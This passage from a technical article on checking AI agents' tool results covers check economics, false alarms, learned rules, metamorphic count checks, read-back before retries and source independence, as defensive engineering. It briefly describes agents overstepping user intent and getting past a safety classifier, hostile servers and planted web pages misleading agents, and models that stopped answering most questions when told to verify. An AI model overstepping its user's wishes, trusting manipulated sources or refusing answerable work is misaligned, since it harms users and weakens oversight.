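Anthropic's gate can't make that comparison because its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but no tool results. Anthropic withholds the results mainly so that hostile text in them can't influence the classifier. It acknowledges that the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found through a query from one it made up. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tests whether a call's arguments are grounded in tool results, but 42 of 101 incorrect calls in its development data broke none of its rules, because the rules covered company policy and not what the user had requested.

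### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose that a check sends every result it flags to a person. Whether it pays depends on six quantities:

- *p*, the fault rate, is the share of results that are wrong.
- *d*, the detection rate, is the share of wrong results that the check flags.
- *f*, the false-alarm rate, is the share of correct results that it flags.
- *L* is the average loss when a wrong result gets through.
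- *r* is the cost of one review.
- *c* is the cost of running the check once.

The check prevents an average loss of p·d·L per result. It costs c every time it runs, plus r whenever it flags something, rightly or wrongly. So it pays if:

p·d·L > c + r·(p·d + (1 − p)·f)

For example, let d be 79.6% and f be 1.39%, the rates that Panthi and Abdelfattah measured for their detector on injected faults. Suppose also that 2% of results are wrong, a review costs $4 and a check costs one cent (all three figures are invented). Out of 1,000 results, the check flags about 16 of the 20 wrong ones and about 14 of the 980 correct ones. Reviewing the flagged results costs about $118 and running the check costs $10, so each caught error costs about $8. The check is worth running if a wrong result would cost more than $8 on average.

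A less selective check is worth using only when the potential loss is much larger. An earlier version of the detector, which used only schemas, caught 55% of faults and flagged 18% of correct results. With the other figures unchanged, it saves money only when the loss exceeds about $69.

L should account for the chance that the agent uses the wrong result. If an email containing the error would cost $100, and the agent would carry 40% of such errors into the email, L is $40.

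The rule also assumes that the reviewer always catches the error, which may not be true. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which only 13.6% rejected a dangerous command planted among routine approval requests. If reviewers caught only that share of flagged errors, the break-even loss in the example would rise from $8 to about $59. Reviewers would probably do better than the testers if the harness showed them what looked wrong.

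Anand and Singh apply similar reasoning to choosing between two checks. The stronger check is worth using only if its extra cost is less than the additional losses it prevents. At a 2% fault rate and a $50 loss per missed fault, raising detection from 79.6% to 95% is worth about 15 cents per result, before counting any change in review costs.

### Why many flags are false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 1.39% sounds low, but correct results usually far outnumber wrong ones. The share of flags that are real therefore depends heavily on the fault rate. With the same detection rate, false-alarm rate and costs as in the $8 example:

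| Fault rate | Flags that are real | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | $86 |
| 1% | 37% | $12 |
| 2% | 54% | $8 |
| 10% | 86% | $5 |
| 50% | 98% | $4 |

Experiments often inject far more faults than a working system would have. Dip and colleagues, for instance, compare methods at fault rates from 10% to 50%. At those rates, nearly every flag from this check would mark a real fault, but at a rate of 1%, almost two in three flags would be false alarms.

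False alarms also accumulate over a task. If they are independent, 20 correct results will produce at least one false alarm about 24% of the time, or 98% of the time with the schema-only detector. But false alarms may cluster, because an unusual but correct record can fail the same check whenever the agent requests it. Dip and colleagues found that false alarms from learned checks, which look for patterns seen in past good results, recur when the harness repeats the call. With clustering, more tasks would have no false alarms, but some would have several.

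Rearranging the rule gives the highest false-alarm rate worth accepting:

f < (p·d·(L − r) − c) / (r·(1 − p))

At a 1% fault rate, with the same detection rate and costs, the false-alarm limit is about 3% if a wrong result costs $20 and 19% if it costs $100. At $1,000 the limit exceeds 100%, so even having a person review every result would cost less than having no check. A single limit for the whole agent therefore makes little sense, because a developer can tolerate many more false alarms before a large payment than before a draft.

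*Think Before You Act* set its limits by trial, dropping any question that produced confident objections to more than 10% of a tool's calls in development. It also turned off a check on the airline agent's transfers to human staff because the check had flagged 26% of transfers in tasks that the agent otherwise solved.

Another option is to make each flag less disruptive. Anthropic's gate has a fast first stage that wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage that examines only the flagged actions and cuts the false alarm rate to 0.4%. An agent whose action is wrongly blocked usually finds another way to proceed, so most of the remaining false alarms lead to one retry. But the second stage also clears some actions that the first stage correctly flagged. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what its user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share of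 dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

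## Checking a result by itself, and what that cannot show

The checks that take the least compute use only a tool result and the call that produced it. They need no further queries and no second model, so a harness can run them on every result.

Suppose an agent asks a shop's order system for the orders that customer 812 placed in November 2026, and gets one record back. The record lists a kettle at −$40, a toaster at $60, delivery at $5 and a total of $105. The order date is 12 November, the shipping date is 14 November, and the last update was an hour ago. Eight checks apply to this invented record, roughly from weakest to strongest:

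| Check | What it tests here | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prices are numbers and dates are dates | Pass |
| Required fields | No field is missing | Pass |
| Range and units | Every price is in dollars and above zero | Fail |
| Echoed argument | The customer number is the one in the request | Pass |
| Freshness | The last update is less than a day old | Pass |
| Date order | The shop did not ship before the customer ordered | Pass |
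| Arithmetic | Prices and delivery add up to the total | Fail |
| Filter | The order date falls in November 2026 | Pass |

A schema normally covers the first two checks, but it covers ranges only if its author set limits. The range check flags the kettle's negative price. The arithmetic check fails because the prices and delivery add up to $25, while the stated total is $105. That total would be right if the kettle cost $40, so the minus sign is probably the mistake.

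Slightly different errors would have been harder to catch. If the shop's system had calculated the total from the wrong price, the total would have been $25 and only the range check would have caught the error. If the system had returned $45 for the kettle and $110 for the total, the record would have passed all eight checks.

The later checks are generally stronger because fewer wrong values can pass them. Any number passes a type check, but only one total passes the arithmetic check for a given set of prices.

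Some of these rules have exceptions that developers need to know. For example, a refund can correctly have a negative price. In a simulated shop, Panthi and Abdelfattah applied the rule that a customer's net payment equals the total of the items only to orders that had not been cancelled. A freshness check needs a timestamp showing when the data was last updated, rather than the time of the reply, because a server can reply with old data.

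### Checking each record in a list

When a tool returns a list, the harness can check that every record matches the filter in the request. Dip and colleagues also check that no record appears twice and that the length of the list matches the total the server reported. These checks are exact because a correct reply must pass them. The researchers reviewed 84 operations in the documentation of 13 public APIs and found that 47 allow the filter check.

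This check would probably have caught the discarded filter in the people search, provided that each record gave the size of the person's company. Because 82% of the records were outside the requested range, three picked at random would all be within the range only about one time in 180, so the harness would rarely need to read past the first page. Even with iNaturalist's smaller error, a random page of ten records would look correct less than 1% of the time. The check is less likely to catch an error if the server sorts the best matches first, because the first page may then contain only records that match the request.

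The filter check can't detect records that the server failed to return. If a server silently drops half of the matching records and reports the number it returned as the total, the list passes all three tests.

### Rules that a developer writes

Software engineers have checked results in this way for decades. In design by contract, an approach associated with Bertrand Meyer, each part of a program has a precondition, which must be true before another part calls it, and a postcondition, which must be true when it finishes. If a postcondition fails, the fault lies in the part that did the work, not the part that called it.

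*ToolGate*, a framework by Liu, Peng and colleagues (not the image-tool study of the same name), gives each of an agent's tools a contract of this kind. The framework keeps a store of trusted facts, each with a name, a value and a type. The agent can call a tool only if the store satisfies the tool's precondition. The framework then tests the result against the tool's postcondition, which can cover the result's structure, types, ranges and meaning. It updates the store only if the result passes, and otherwise discards the result.

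The postcondition can refer to facts already in the store as well as to the new result. For the order above, it could require positive prices, a total that adds up, and the customer number the agent looked up earlier.

With GPT-5.2, *ToolGate* completed 45% of the repository-management tasks in a benchmark of real-world tools, compared with 39% for the best alternative. That comparison doesn't show how much the postconditions contributed, because the framework also changes how the agent finds and chooses tools.

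The main drawback is the work of writing the rules and revising them whenever a tool changes. Dip and colleagues describe *ToolGate*'s postconditions as hand-written. The work is manageable for an agent with ten tools but much less practical for a collection like ToolBench, another benchmark in the *ToolGate* study, which contains more than 16,000 APIs.

### Rules learned from good results

A program can instead infer the rules from examples. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a tool that records values while a program runs and reports properties that held every time. It looks for 75 kinds of property, such as a variable that is never zero or two variables with a linear relationship.

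The researchers warn that a property can hold in every recorded run without being true in general. In one example, their tool examined a program that stores a stack of objects and reported that the stack never contained an empty entry. The program allowed empty entries, but the test runs had never added one. To reduce such mistakes, the tool reports only properties that it estimates are unlikely to have arisen by chance.

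Panthi and Abdelfattah's Outcome Monitors apply the same idea to tool results. On ToolMaze, the benchmark of simulated tools, the method works as follows:

1. The researchers collect calls and results from 400 workflows in which nothing failed. They split the workflows into five parts, and test each part only with rules learned from the others.
2. For each tool, the program records which fields appear in every result, which appear in any result, and what types their values have.
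3. It then looks for the patterns in the table below. It keeps a pattern as a rule only if it held in every example and there were enough examples.
4. When the agent calls a tool, the detector compares the result with that tool's rules and flags any that it breaks.

| Rule | Example or meaning | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Echoed argument | The flight number matches the request | 2 calls |
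| Positive value | The price is above zero | 3 results |
| Known category | The currency is one seen before | 4 results, with at most 8 different values |
| Linear relation | One number predicts another | 4 results, with at least 3 distinct values |
| Date order | One date never falls after another | 2 results |

Learning the rules takes less than two seconds and requires no model calls. The program accepted 15,041 of 15,551 candidate rules across its five overlapping sets. When the detector flags a result, it only attaches a warning and does not control what the agent does next.

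The minimums are low. A linear relation, y = αx + β with constants α and β, can fit any two points with different x values exactly, so a third distinct point may be the only real test that a rule has passed. One learned rule linked a shopping cart's subtotal to the number of items in it. The simulated carts evidently fit this pattern, but in a real shop it would hold only if every item cost about the same.

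To decide how far to trust a learned rule, Dip and colleagues estimate the chance that the next good result will break it. If the rule has held for *n* good results, they put that chance at 1/(*n* + 2), which is 25% after two examples, 17% after four and 1% after 98. The formula doesn't take into account what the rule is about, so it overestimates the chance for an obvious rule, such as one requiring a flight number to match the request. But it shows that two or four examples alone are weak evidence for a rule.

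### How many faults the learned rules catch

In Panthi and Abdelfattah's main test, the detector had learned rules for 94.2% of the faulty results and flagged 84.5% of those, which gives an overall detection rate of 79.6%. About seven in ten of the faults it missed were in results it had rules for, but the wrong values didn't break those rules.

The detector's 1.39% false-alarm rate applies to single results. In a separate test with no faults, 14 of 114 whole runs (12%) had at least one false alarm.

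The earlier schema-only detector did much worse on both measures, but schemas are not always a poor source of rules. On AppWorld, a set of simulated apps with published response schemas, a schema check raised no false alarms in 38 fault-free runs. However, it looked only for missing required fields and wrong types, which were the only kinds of fault in that experiment.

The 79.6% may overstate the detector's performance for a similar reason, because, as the researchers acknowledge, ToolMaze's faults may resemble the patterns it looks for. They therefore obtained eight new types of fault from an author who had seen Wu's categories of real incidents but not the detector's rules. Detection fell to 46% (35 of 76 faulty results), and a repeat with a second model gave 45%.

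Detection depended heavily on what the fault changed. The detector caught 83% of faults that rules about structured values could express, but only 22% of faults inside plausible text. For example, it flagged 8 of 10 results in which values had shifted into the wrong fields, and 7 of 10 with an out-of-date status. It flagged only 3 of 10 error pages that arrived as content, the kind of fault in the paper's opening example from Wu's system. It flagged 1 of 9 results with a substituted reference number and none of the 8 truncated results.

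Truncated results matter most because partial data often misleads agents. A truncated list usually has the right fields, the right types and believable values.

The detector's results on real traffic also suggest caution, because there it mainly checked responses against a schema learned from examples. For each public tool, it learned rules from 45 recorded responses and was tested on 20 others. Unexpected fields caused 62% of the flags, and missing fields, error fields and wrong types caused another 34%. Violations of rules about values and relations caused only about 4%. Many of the flagged differences may have been harmless, since a public API can add a field without anything being wrong.

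### Wrong results that break no rule

Dip and colleagues tested learned rules on a harder kind of error. Their agents answered questions about a catalogue of 400 records, such as how many were tumour samples that had passed quality control. The server returned only a count. In the faulty runs, it made errors such as ignoring one of the conditions, capping the total or adding one to it.

The learned rules flagged a count in 3.5% of the faulty runs and 6.2% of the clean ones, so a flag was no evidence that the count was wrong. Even when the harness blocked every count that broke a learned rule, agents gave wrong answers in 70.9% of faulty runs, compared with 74.0% when nothing checked the counts.

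Better rules would not solve this. Suppose 61 records meet both conditions, but the server ignores one condition and returns 143. That is a whole number between 0 and 400, in the right field, and a correct server would return the same reply if 143 records in the catalogue met both conditions. The call would also be the same, so a check that uses only the call and the reply must treat the two cases the same way. If it never rejects a correct result, it must accept this wrong one.

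A developer could accept some false alarms and reject any count above 100. That check would catch the 143, but it would also reject correct answers to broader questions and still pass a wrong count of 90. The inflated count from the people search would pass such checks for the same reason.

API developers could make some of these errors visible. If each reply listed the filters the server had applied, the harness could compare them with the request. Dip and colleagues recommend that APIs reject parameters they don't recognise and report when they have cut a page short, so that a simple check can detect failures that would otherwise be silent.

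### True results that break a rule

Learned rules can also flag correct results that are unlike any of the examples. Suppose 5% of a shop's orders are in a currency other than dollars. Four randomly chosen orders would all be in dollars 81% of the time. The detector could then learn that dollars are the only valid currency and flag every correct order in another one. With 45 examples, the chance that all of them are in dollars drops to 10%. But even a large set of past results won't include a currency that the shop has only just started accepting.

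A well-known story from outside AI is that NASA failed to discover the ozone hole over Antarctica because its software had thrown out the low readings as errors. RealClimate (2017), a blog by climate scientists, calls the story "mostly true, but not quite".

Richard McPeters, who led the NASA team that processed the data, gave a fuller account in a letter that Pukelsheim (1990) printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. The satellite instrument made about 50 million measurements a year, and some were bound to be faulty. The software therefore flagged readings below 180 Dobson units, the standard unit for the amount of ozone overhead, but didn't delete them. The limit was reasonable, because nobody had reported a reliable measurement that low before 1983.

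In October 1983, ozone over Antarctica fell below the limit, and the number of flags rose suddenly when NASA processed that month's data in mid-1984. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) gives a further reason for the flags. The software calculated ozone from 21 standard profiles, built from earlier measurements, with totals from 200 to 650 units. It could not reliably process values far outside that range, so it flagged them.

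Bhartia and McPeters write that the team found the problem within hours. The team first suspected the instrument, because the satellite was well past its planned one-year lifetime, but soon ruled that out. It then compared the readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole, which had reported about 300 units where the satellite measured less than 180. The station had long been trusted, but its figures were wrong this time because its observers had used the wrong wavelengths.

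New data from the station agreed with the satellite in October 1984, and the team submitted its findings to a conference late that year. British scientists published theirs first, in May 1985. The readings had broken the rule because the ozone layer had changed, and the software could not distinguish that change from a failing instrument. The team worked this out because it still had the flagged data, but the faulty ground measurements delayed the team by several months.

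## Checking a result with further queries or a second source

Checks on the result alone can't catch a wrong count that breaks no rule, so the harness needs more information. The simplest way to get it is to send the same call again. Dip and colleagues tested this on ToolMaze by sending every call twice and keeping the second result. When a silent fault affected only the first call to a tool, agents completed 60.4% of the tasks, compared with 39.9% without the repetition. When the fault affected every call, repetition made almost no difference (27.0% against 25.6%).

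A tool that ignores a filter once will usually ignore it again, so repeating the query is less useful than running a different one whose result must be consistent with the first.

### Relations that must hold between answers

In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed checking a program's outputs against each other when nobody knows the right output. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network, where a tester can't easily tell whether a route is the shortest if the network is large. But if every link is equally long in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the shortest route passes through C, the shortest distances from A to C and from C to B must also add up to the total. A program that breaks either relation contains an error, even if the tester doesn't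 know the right distance.

Testers call this kind of requirement, which links the outputs of several runs, a metamorphic relation. Chen and colleagues meant the method for software in daily use as well as software under development, provided follow-up tests in a live system don't modify its database. An agent's harness should observe the same condition, because it can safely repeat a search in several forms but not a payment.

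In *Metamorphic Testing of RESTful Web APIs* (2018), Segura, Parejo and colleagues applied metamorphic testing to Spotify and YouTube. One relation was that changing the number of results per page shouldn't change the total. A Spotify search for albums matching "redhouse" reported 21 albums with 20 per page and 27 with 50 per page, so at least one total was wrong. Spotify's developers traced the fault to an earlier fix. The researchers wrote 60 relations for the two services and found 11 problems, 10 of which the developers or other users confirmed.

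Someone still has to find relations that are true. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) describes this as the method's persistent weakness, because people often guess relations or mine them from data and may get them wrong. True relations are easier to find for search filters, because any correct server must follow the logic of "and" and "not". Segura, Alonso and colleagues (2022) generated hundreds of relations for services such as IMDb and YouTube in a few seconds from a short description of the query parameters.

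### Splitting a count in two

Dip and colleagues use one of these relations to check filtered counts. Suppose an agent asks how many tumour samples in a catalogue passed quality control. The harness sends two further queries, one for tumour samples that did not pass and one for all tumour samples. The first two counts must add up to the third:

N(tumour and passed) + N(tumour and not passed) = N(tumour)

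With invented numbers, the counts might look like this:

| What the server does | Passed | Did not pass | All tumours | Do the counts add up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the filter correctly | 45 | 75 | 120 | Yes, 45 + 75 = 120 |
| Ignores the quality filter | 120 | 120 | 120 | No, 120 + 120 = 240 |
| Adds one to every count | 46 | 76 | 121 | No, 46 + 76 = 122 |
| Matches text loosely | 60 | 60 | 120 | Yes, 60 + 60 = 120 |

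In the last row, the server searches for `pass` anywhere in the text, so it also counts 15 samples marked `pass pending review` and returns 60 instead of 45. The negated query leaves out the same 15, so the counts still add up and the check doesn't catch the error.

The negated query shows whether the server ignored the filter or every sample passed it. In either case, the filtered count and the count of all tumours would both be 120, so comparing them would not be enough. The negated query returns 120 if the server ignored the filter and zero if every sample passed. The harness repeats the test for each condition, so a question with three conditions takes six extra queries.

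The identity also assumes that every record either meets the condition or doesn't. If ten of the 120 tumour samples have no quality-control result, a correct server may return 45 that passed and 65 that did not, which add up to 110. In *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning*, Rigger and Su (2020) add a third query for records where the condition is unknown, which brings the total to 45 + 65 + 10 = 120. They used this to test database software and found 175 bugs, 77 of them logic errors. Dip and colleagues use only two parts, so a developer who copies their check needs to know whether a field can be empty. Their identity held on all 25 live queries they tried, which they acknowledge is a small sample.

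When the counts of a query's parts don't add up to its total, at least one count is wrong, but it may not be the total the agent originally asked for. A report in MySQL's bug database describes a query that counted 25 rows, while the counts for its three parts added up to 2,525. Nobody could tell from those numbers alone whether the error was in the 25 or in one of the parts.

### Swapping a value and checking parameter names

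In a value swap, the harness sends one extra query, identical except for the filter value, and checks whether the count changes. If `organism=human` and `organism=mouse` return the same number of genes, the server has probably ignored the filter. In Dip and colleagues' tests of public APIs, this check caught 26 of the 28 misnamed filters that the servers had ignored.

Two filter values can return the same count by coincidence, especially in a small collection. If swapping the values does change the count, that shows only that the filter has some effect. A server that matches text loosely would still pass this check, because a different word would normally return a different count.

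Dip and colleagues' third check, the parameter check, requires no extra queries. Before a call runs, the harness compares the call's parameter names with the API's published list. If a name isn't on the list, the harness stops the call and gives the agent an error with the permitted names. The agent can then correct a mistake that would otherwise have produced no error.

The parameter check is also the most widely applicable. All 84 documented operations that the researchers reviewed had a published parameter list, while 56 allowed a value swap and only 25 allowed the count identity. These APIs were well documented, so the shares are probably lower for other APIs.

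A validator can catch a bad value only if the API publishes its permitted values as well as its parameter names. Li and colleagues tested models on a people-search parameter for departments, whose description gave only one example of an accepted term. In all 88 attempts, the models sent a term that the server didn't recognise. When the researchers added the accepted terms to the schema, this fell to 0 of 89. But they had found those terms by trial and error, and a developer who does the same should expect the list to be incomplete. A validator with an incomplete list would reject some valid requests.

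### How well the checks worked for agents

Dip and colleagues tested the count identity on the same 36 catalogue questions on which the learned rules had failed. Each question had two or three conditions, and each fault affected every call. The researchers could grade the answers exactly because they had invented the records.

Seven open-weight models took the full test, and three frontier models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna) took part of it. The 74.0% rate of wrong answers in unchecked faulty runs is an average over the open models, whose rates ranged from 32% to 87%. The frontier models did no better, with rates from 59.0% to 89.4%. Sol's rate of 89.4% was higher than any open model's.

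The researchers also tested the count identity without a model. It flagged 97.2% of faulty results on the six types of fault they had planned for, and no correct results from a fault-free server. They then wrote six new types of fault. The identity flagged 79 of the 132 wrong counts these produced (60%) and 43 of the 84 right ones. All 53 wrong counts it missed came from two faults, one that matched word stems instead of exact values and one that counted some records twice. The 60% figure is probably the better guide to faults a developer hasn't anticipated.

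The harness should run these queries itself. When the researchers told the frontier models to run them instead, wrong answers fell from 70.2% to 4.5%, but correct answers on fault-free tasks also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%. The models had apparently stopped answering most questions. The open models kept answering and were still wrong in 56.2% of faulty runs. Even when the harness runs the check, the results depend heavily on whether it withholds a count that fails or only warns the agent about it.

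The researchers also gave agents real tasks on nine public APIs, with documentation in which they had changed one filter name. This is a narrower test than the invented catalogue, but the servers and their faults were real. The results for the open models were:

| Harness | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 89.8% | 3.5% |
| Every call sent twice | 89.5% | 3.2% |
| Value swap alone | 17.8% | 25.7% |
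| Parameter check alone | 21.0% | 70.8% |

The value swap and the parameter check prevented about the same number of wrong answers, but agents with the parameter check gave far more correct ones. An agent learns from the value swap only that its filter had no effect. The parameter check also supplies the permitted names, and the agent can usually find the right one.

Most of the remaining errors came from APIs such as NCBI's gene database, where the filters sit inside one long search phrase. The parameter check confirms that the phrase is passed in a valid parameter, but it can't test whether the phrase makes sense. It also didn't help when the researchers changed a date format instead of a filter name, and every answer was wrong. With the full set of checks, which includes the value swap, 20.0% of answers were wrong but only 2.9% were correct, because the agents mostly reported that they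 couldn't determine the count.

The researchers later replayed the final queries behind 60 of the remaining wrong answers and found that the count identity would have caught eight. In 14 cases, the agent had dropped one of the user's conditions, leaving only one to send. In the other 38, the agent had written a different query whose counts added up, for example by searching for plain words instead of using the proper field. The check tests whether the server answered the request it received, so it can miss cases where the agent sent the wrong request.

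### Comparing three calls

Li and colleagues built their three-call probe to measure silent failures, and a developer can use it to find which tools need extra checks. For each parameter, they sent a base request without it, one with a valid value, and one with a plausible mistake. They compared the number of results and the first five records.

| What the mistaken value returned | What it shows |
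|---|---|
| An error | The failure was loud |
| The same as the valid value | The server understood the mistake |
| Nothing, although the valid value found records | The server silently failed to recognise it |
| The same as the base request | The server silently discarded the filter |
| Anything else | The server silently reinterpreted it |

The comparison is easy to get wrong, and the researchers added several controls after seeing their data. They excluded parameters whose valid value had no effect, and another 22 of the 135 parameters because the API rejected the value they had thought was valid.

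The researchers sent each base request twice to find results that changed even when the request didn't. Five endpoints gave different results the second time, so they discarded all 37 altered calls to those endpoints, 17 of which they had scored as silent failures. Another vendor returned a plain "bad request" error when calls came too quickly, so the researchers spaced out their calls and repeated each rejected one before counting it as an honest error.

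The size of the result set matters too, because a working filter may easily leave a short list unchanged. Of 19 parameters that accept free text, nine appeared to have no effect, but the researchers trusted the finding for only two. The searches for those two covered more than 246 million records, while the searches for the other seven returned between 2 and 50.

The probe is less suitable for checking calls during a task because it needs a value that is known to work, and an agent that had one would have sent it in the first place. Without such a value, an empty result is very hard to interpret. Li and colleagues suggest repeating the search without the filter, but this shows only that the database contains records, not that the server recognised the term. The count identity doesn't help either. If a server doesn't recognise `human_resources`, it might return a count of 0 people in that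 department and 5,000 outside it. These add up to the total of 5,000, as they would if the department were really empty.

Nor can the probe detect a semantic downgrade, such as a search for used cars when the user wanted certified pre-owned ones.

### Extra queries and changing data

Extra queries take time. In Dip and colleagues' catalogue test, an average faulty run took 18.9 seconds with their full set of checks and 9.2 seconds without any. The checks also almost tripled the number of tokens used (the pieces of text that models process and providers usually charge for), mainly because the agents took more turns.

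A harness can use fewer queries by testing the conditions in random order and stopping at the first failure. This caught just as many faults as the full check and reduced the average number of extra queries on faulty results from 5.2 to 2.3. It saves nothing on correct results, which never fail a condition and so still need an average of 5.2 queries, and most results in ordinary use are correct. Testing one random condition always takes two queries and caught 88.4% of the faults. But when the server ignored one particular field, it caught only a third of those faults, compared with 83.3% for the full check.

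Live data can also mislead these checks, because counts may change between queries. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the same query returned 3,216,043 records and then, two calls later, 3,216,042. Such a change can break the count identity even when the server is working correctly. It can also make a value swap miss a fault, because the count changes even if the server ignores the filter. In the date-format test above, this was why four of the seven wrong answers got past the full set of checks.

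Li and colleagues set a tolerance for each endpoint by repeating the base request. A harness could do the same and require that swapping a value change the count by more than the normal drift. However, with a tolerance of a few records, the check would miss an error of that size.

### Reading back before repeating an action

Repeating a search is usually harmless, but repeating a payment may charge the customer twice. When Dip and colleagues sent every ToolMaze call twice, agents repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run on average. The average was 0.24 with a harness that repeated only calls whose results had failed a check.

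A timeout makes this mistake tempting. The agent sees an error and tries again, but the server may have completed the action before the connection failed. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, recommend reading the state of the system before retrying. Their method works as follows:

1. The harness sends the action with an idempotency key, a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out again.
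2. If the reply leaves the outcome unclear, the harness waits briefly and looks up whether the action took effect.
3. If it did, the harness reports success. If it did not, the harness retries with the same key. If the answer is still unclear, the harness waits and looks again.

The lookup has to check everything the action should have changed. Checking only that an invoice exists, for example, would miss a wrong amount.

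The researchers tested this in a simulated business system with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send a single welcome message. In the other, it had to enter and record an invoice. They ran each combination of task, method and fault level 25 times and counted the runs in which the agent repeated an action:

| Fault level | Customer, plain retry | Customer, read back first | Invoice, plain retry | Invoice, read back first |
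|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

At the high fault level, reading back also raised the success rate on the customer task from 64% to 100%. The invoice task left little room for improvement, because plain retries already succeeded at least 96% of the time.

Mansoor and colleagues describe the reduction in repeated actions as significant in every setting, but for the customer task the p-values are 0.0502 at the low fault level and 0.0622 at the medium level, both above the usual limit of 0.05. Still, the rate fell in all six settings, so the effect is probably real. Its size is less certain because the comparison agent was told to retry without checking and to leave out the keys.

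In a separate test on the customer task, the researchers had agents read back without retrying. Agents repeated an action in about 20% of these runs, compared with 28% when they could retry after reading back and 42% with plain retries. The gap between 20% and 28% may be due to chance, but the result suggests that most of the benefit comes from reading back.

A lookup's result can also be out of date. Many systems take a moment to show a change, so a harness that checks too soon may miss a payment that went through and send it again. Waiting reduces this risk, and an idempotency key removes most of the remaining risk, but only if the server supports such keys.

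Mansoor and colleagues' procedure reads back only after an unclear reply and accepts a reply that reports success. To catch silent failures, a harness would also have to read back after apparent successes. For instance, if a booking agent reports that it has booked a flight, the harness can look for the reservation in the airline's database. Dip and colleagues list this check among those they did not test.

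### When agreement is evidence

All these checks look for one service's mistakes using that service's results. A second source can catch an error that the first repeats, but only if the second source doesn't share it.

Suppose two sources are each wrong 10% of the time, and when both are wrong they give the same false answer half the time. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is wrong only about 0.6% of the time. If the second source copies the first in half of all cases, that rises to about 5.8%. If it always copies, agreement adds no information and the answer is still wrong 10% of the time.

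Separate work does not guarantee independent errors. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested a method in which several people write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. Advocates of the method assumed that the programs would fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work and ran one million random tests on each version.

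Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded in 99% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same test only about 130 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two of the tests eight programs failed together.

Some of these failures came from similar mistakes. For example, more than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities, so having the same teachers could not alone explain the faults. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to make the same error.

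We can't tell from the 1,255 cases how often two programs would have agreed on a wrong answer. Each program produced 241 outputs per test, and the researchers counted a failure if any of them was wrong, so two programs could fail the same test in different ways. The experiment also covered only one fairly small problem. It still shows that multiplying the versions' failure rates can greatly overstate how reliable they are together, though it doesn't show that a second version is useless.

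This matters again because language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper, as *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. An agent could easily write a second program to check the first. But if the same model writes both, there is even less reason to expect different mistakes than there was with Knight and Leveson's students.

Web pages can share an error more directly, by copying it. If ten news sites reprint one agency's report, an agent that reads all ten still has only one source. The same applies to two data vendors that resell the same database, or two search tools that use the same index. So the agent should find out where each source got its information and, if possible, check one that was produced independently. For example, a company's published accounts are much better confirmation of its revenue than a second article, which is weak evidence.

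If two sources disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. NASA's satellite team had this problem when a trusted ground station contradicted its correct ozone readings. A harness that always uses the more established source would have rejected the correct readings.

### Deliberately misleading results

Dip and colleagues also tested a server built to mislead. It inflates every filtered count and adjusts its replies to the follow-up queries so that the numbers still add up. In the tumour example, it could report 60 samples that passed and 60 that did not, just as the loosely matching server did by accident. The full count check caught only 2.8% of these false counts, and choosing the conditions at random didn't help. If a server's false answers are consistent with one another, querying it further will not expose them.

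A second source can help catch a false result, but an attacker may control that source too. A seller who plants a false recall notice about a competitor's product on one page can repeat it on a forum and a review site. An agent that searches for confirmation will then find these copies, which may look unrelated because different sites host them. Their agreement is still some evidence, since making several convincing pages takes more effort than making one, but it is much weaker evidence than agreement between sources that nobody is trying to manipulate.

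A developer choosing a second source should consider who can change it. A seller can probably write to a forum but not to a safety regulator's list of recalls, so the harness should check the recall list before the agent acts on a claim about a product's safety. The developer should also choose the source in advance, because an agent that follows a link from the suspicious page is using a source the attacker chose.

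## Asking a language model to judge the result

Developers have to tailor rules and extra queries to each tool, and some tools allow neither. They can instead ask a language model whether a result looks right, which takes a few lines of prompt and works with any tool. The benefit varied across experiments. The best prompts reduced the use of wrong results by about a quarter, while others had no effect.

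### Instructions in the prompt

Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on six models. COMPARE told the model to compare tool results with its own knowledge and the constraints of the task. VERIFY told it to make further tool calls when a result conflicted with what it expected. DISCLOSE told it to report conflicts to the user and explain the basis for its answer. The table gives the adoption rate for plausible errors, with the accuracy on correct results in brackets:

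| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% (94.2%) | 39.0% (68.1%) | 40.2% (99.8%) |
| COMPARE | 67.6% (90.9%) | 29.3% (63.7%) | 31.2% (100.0%) |
| VERIFY | 70.0% (94.2%) | 35.2% (69.9%) | 30.4% (99.9%) |
| DISCLOSE | 72.0% (93.3%) | 38.0% (66.4%) | 38.6% (99.9%) |

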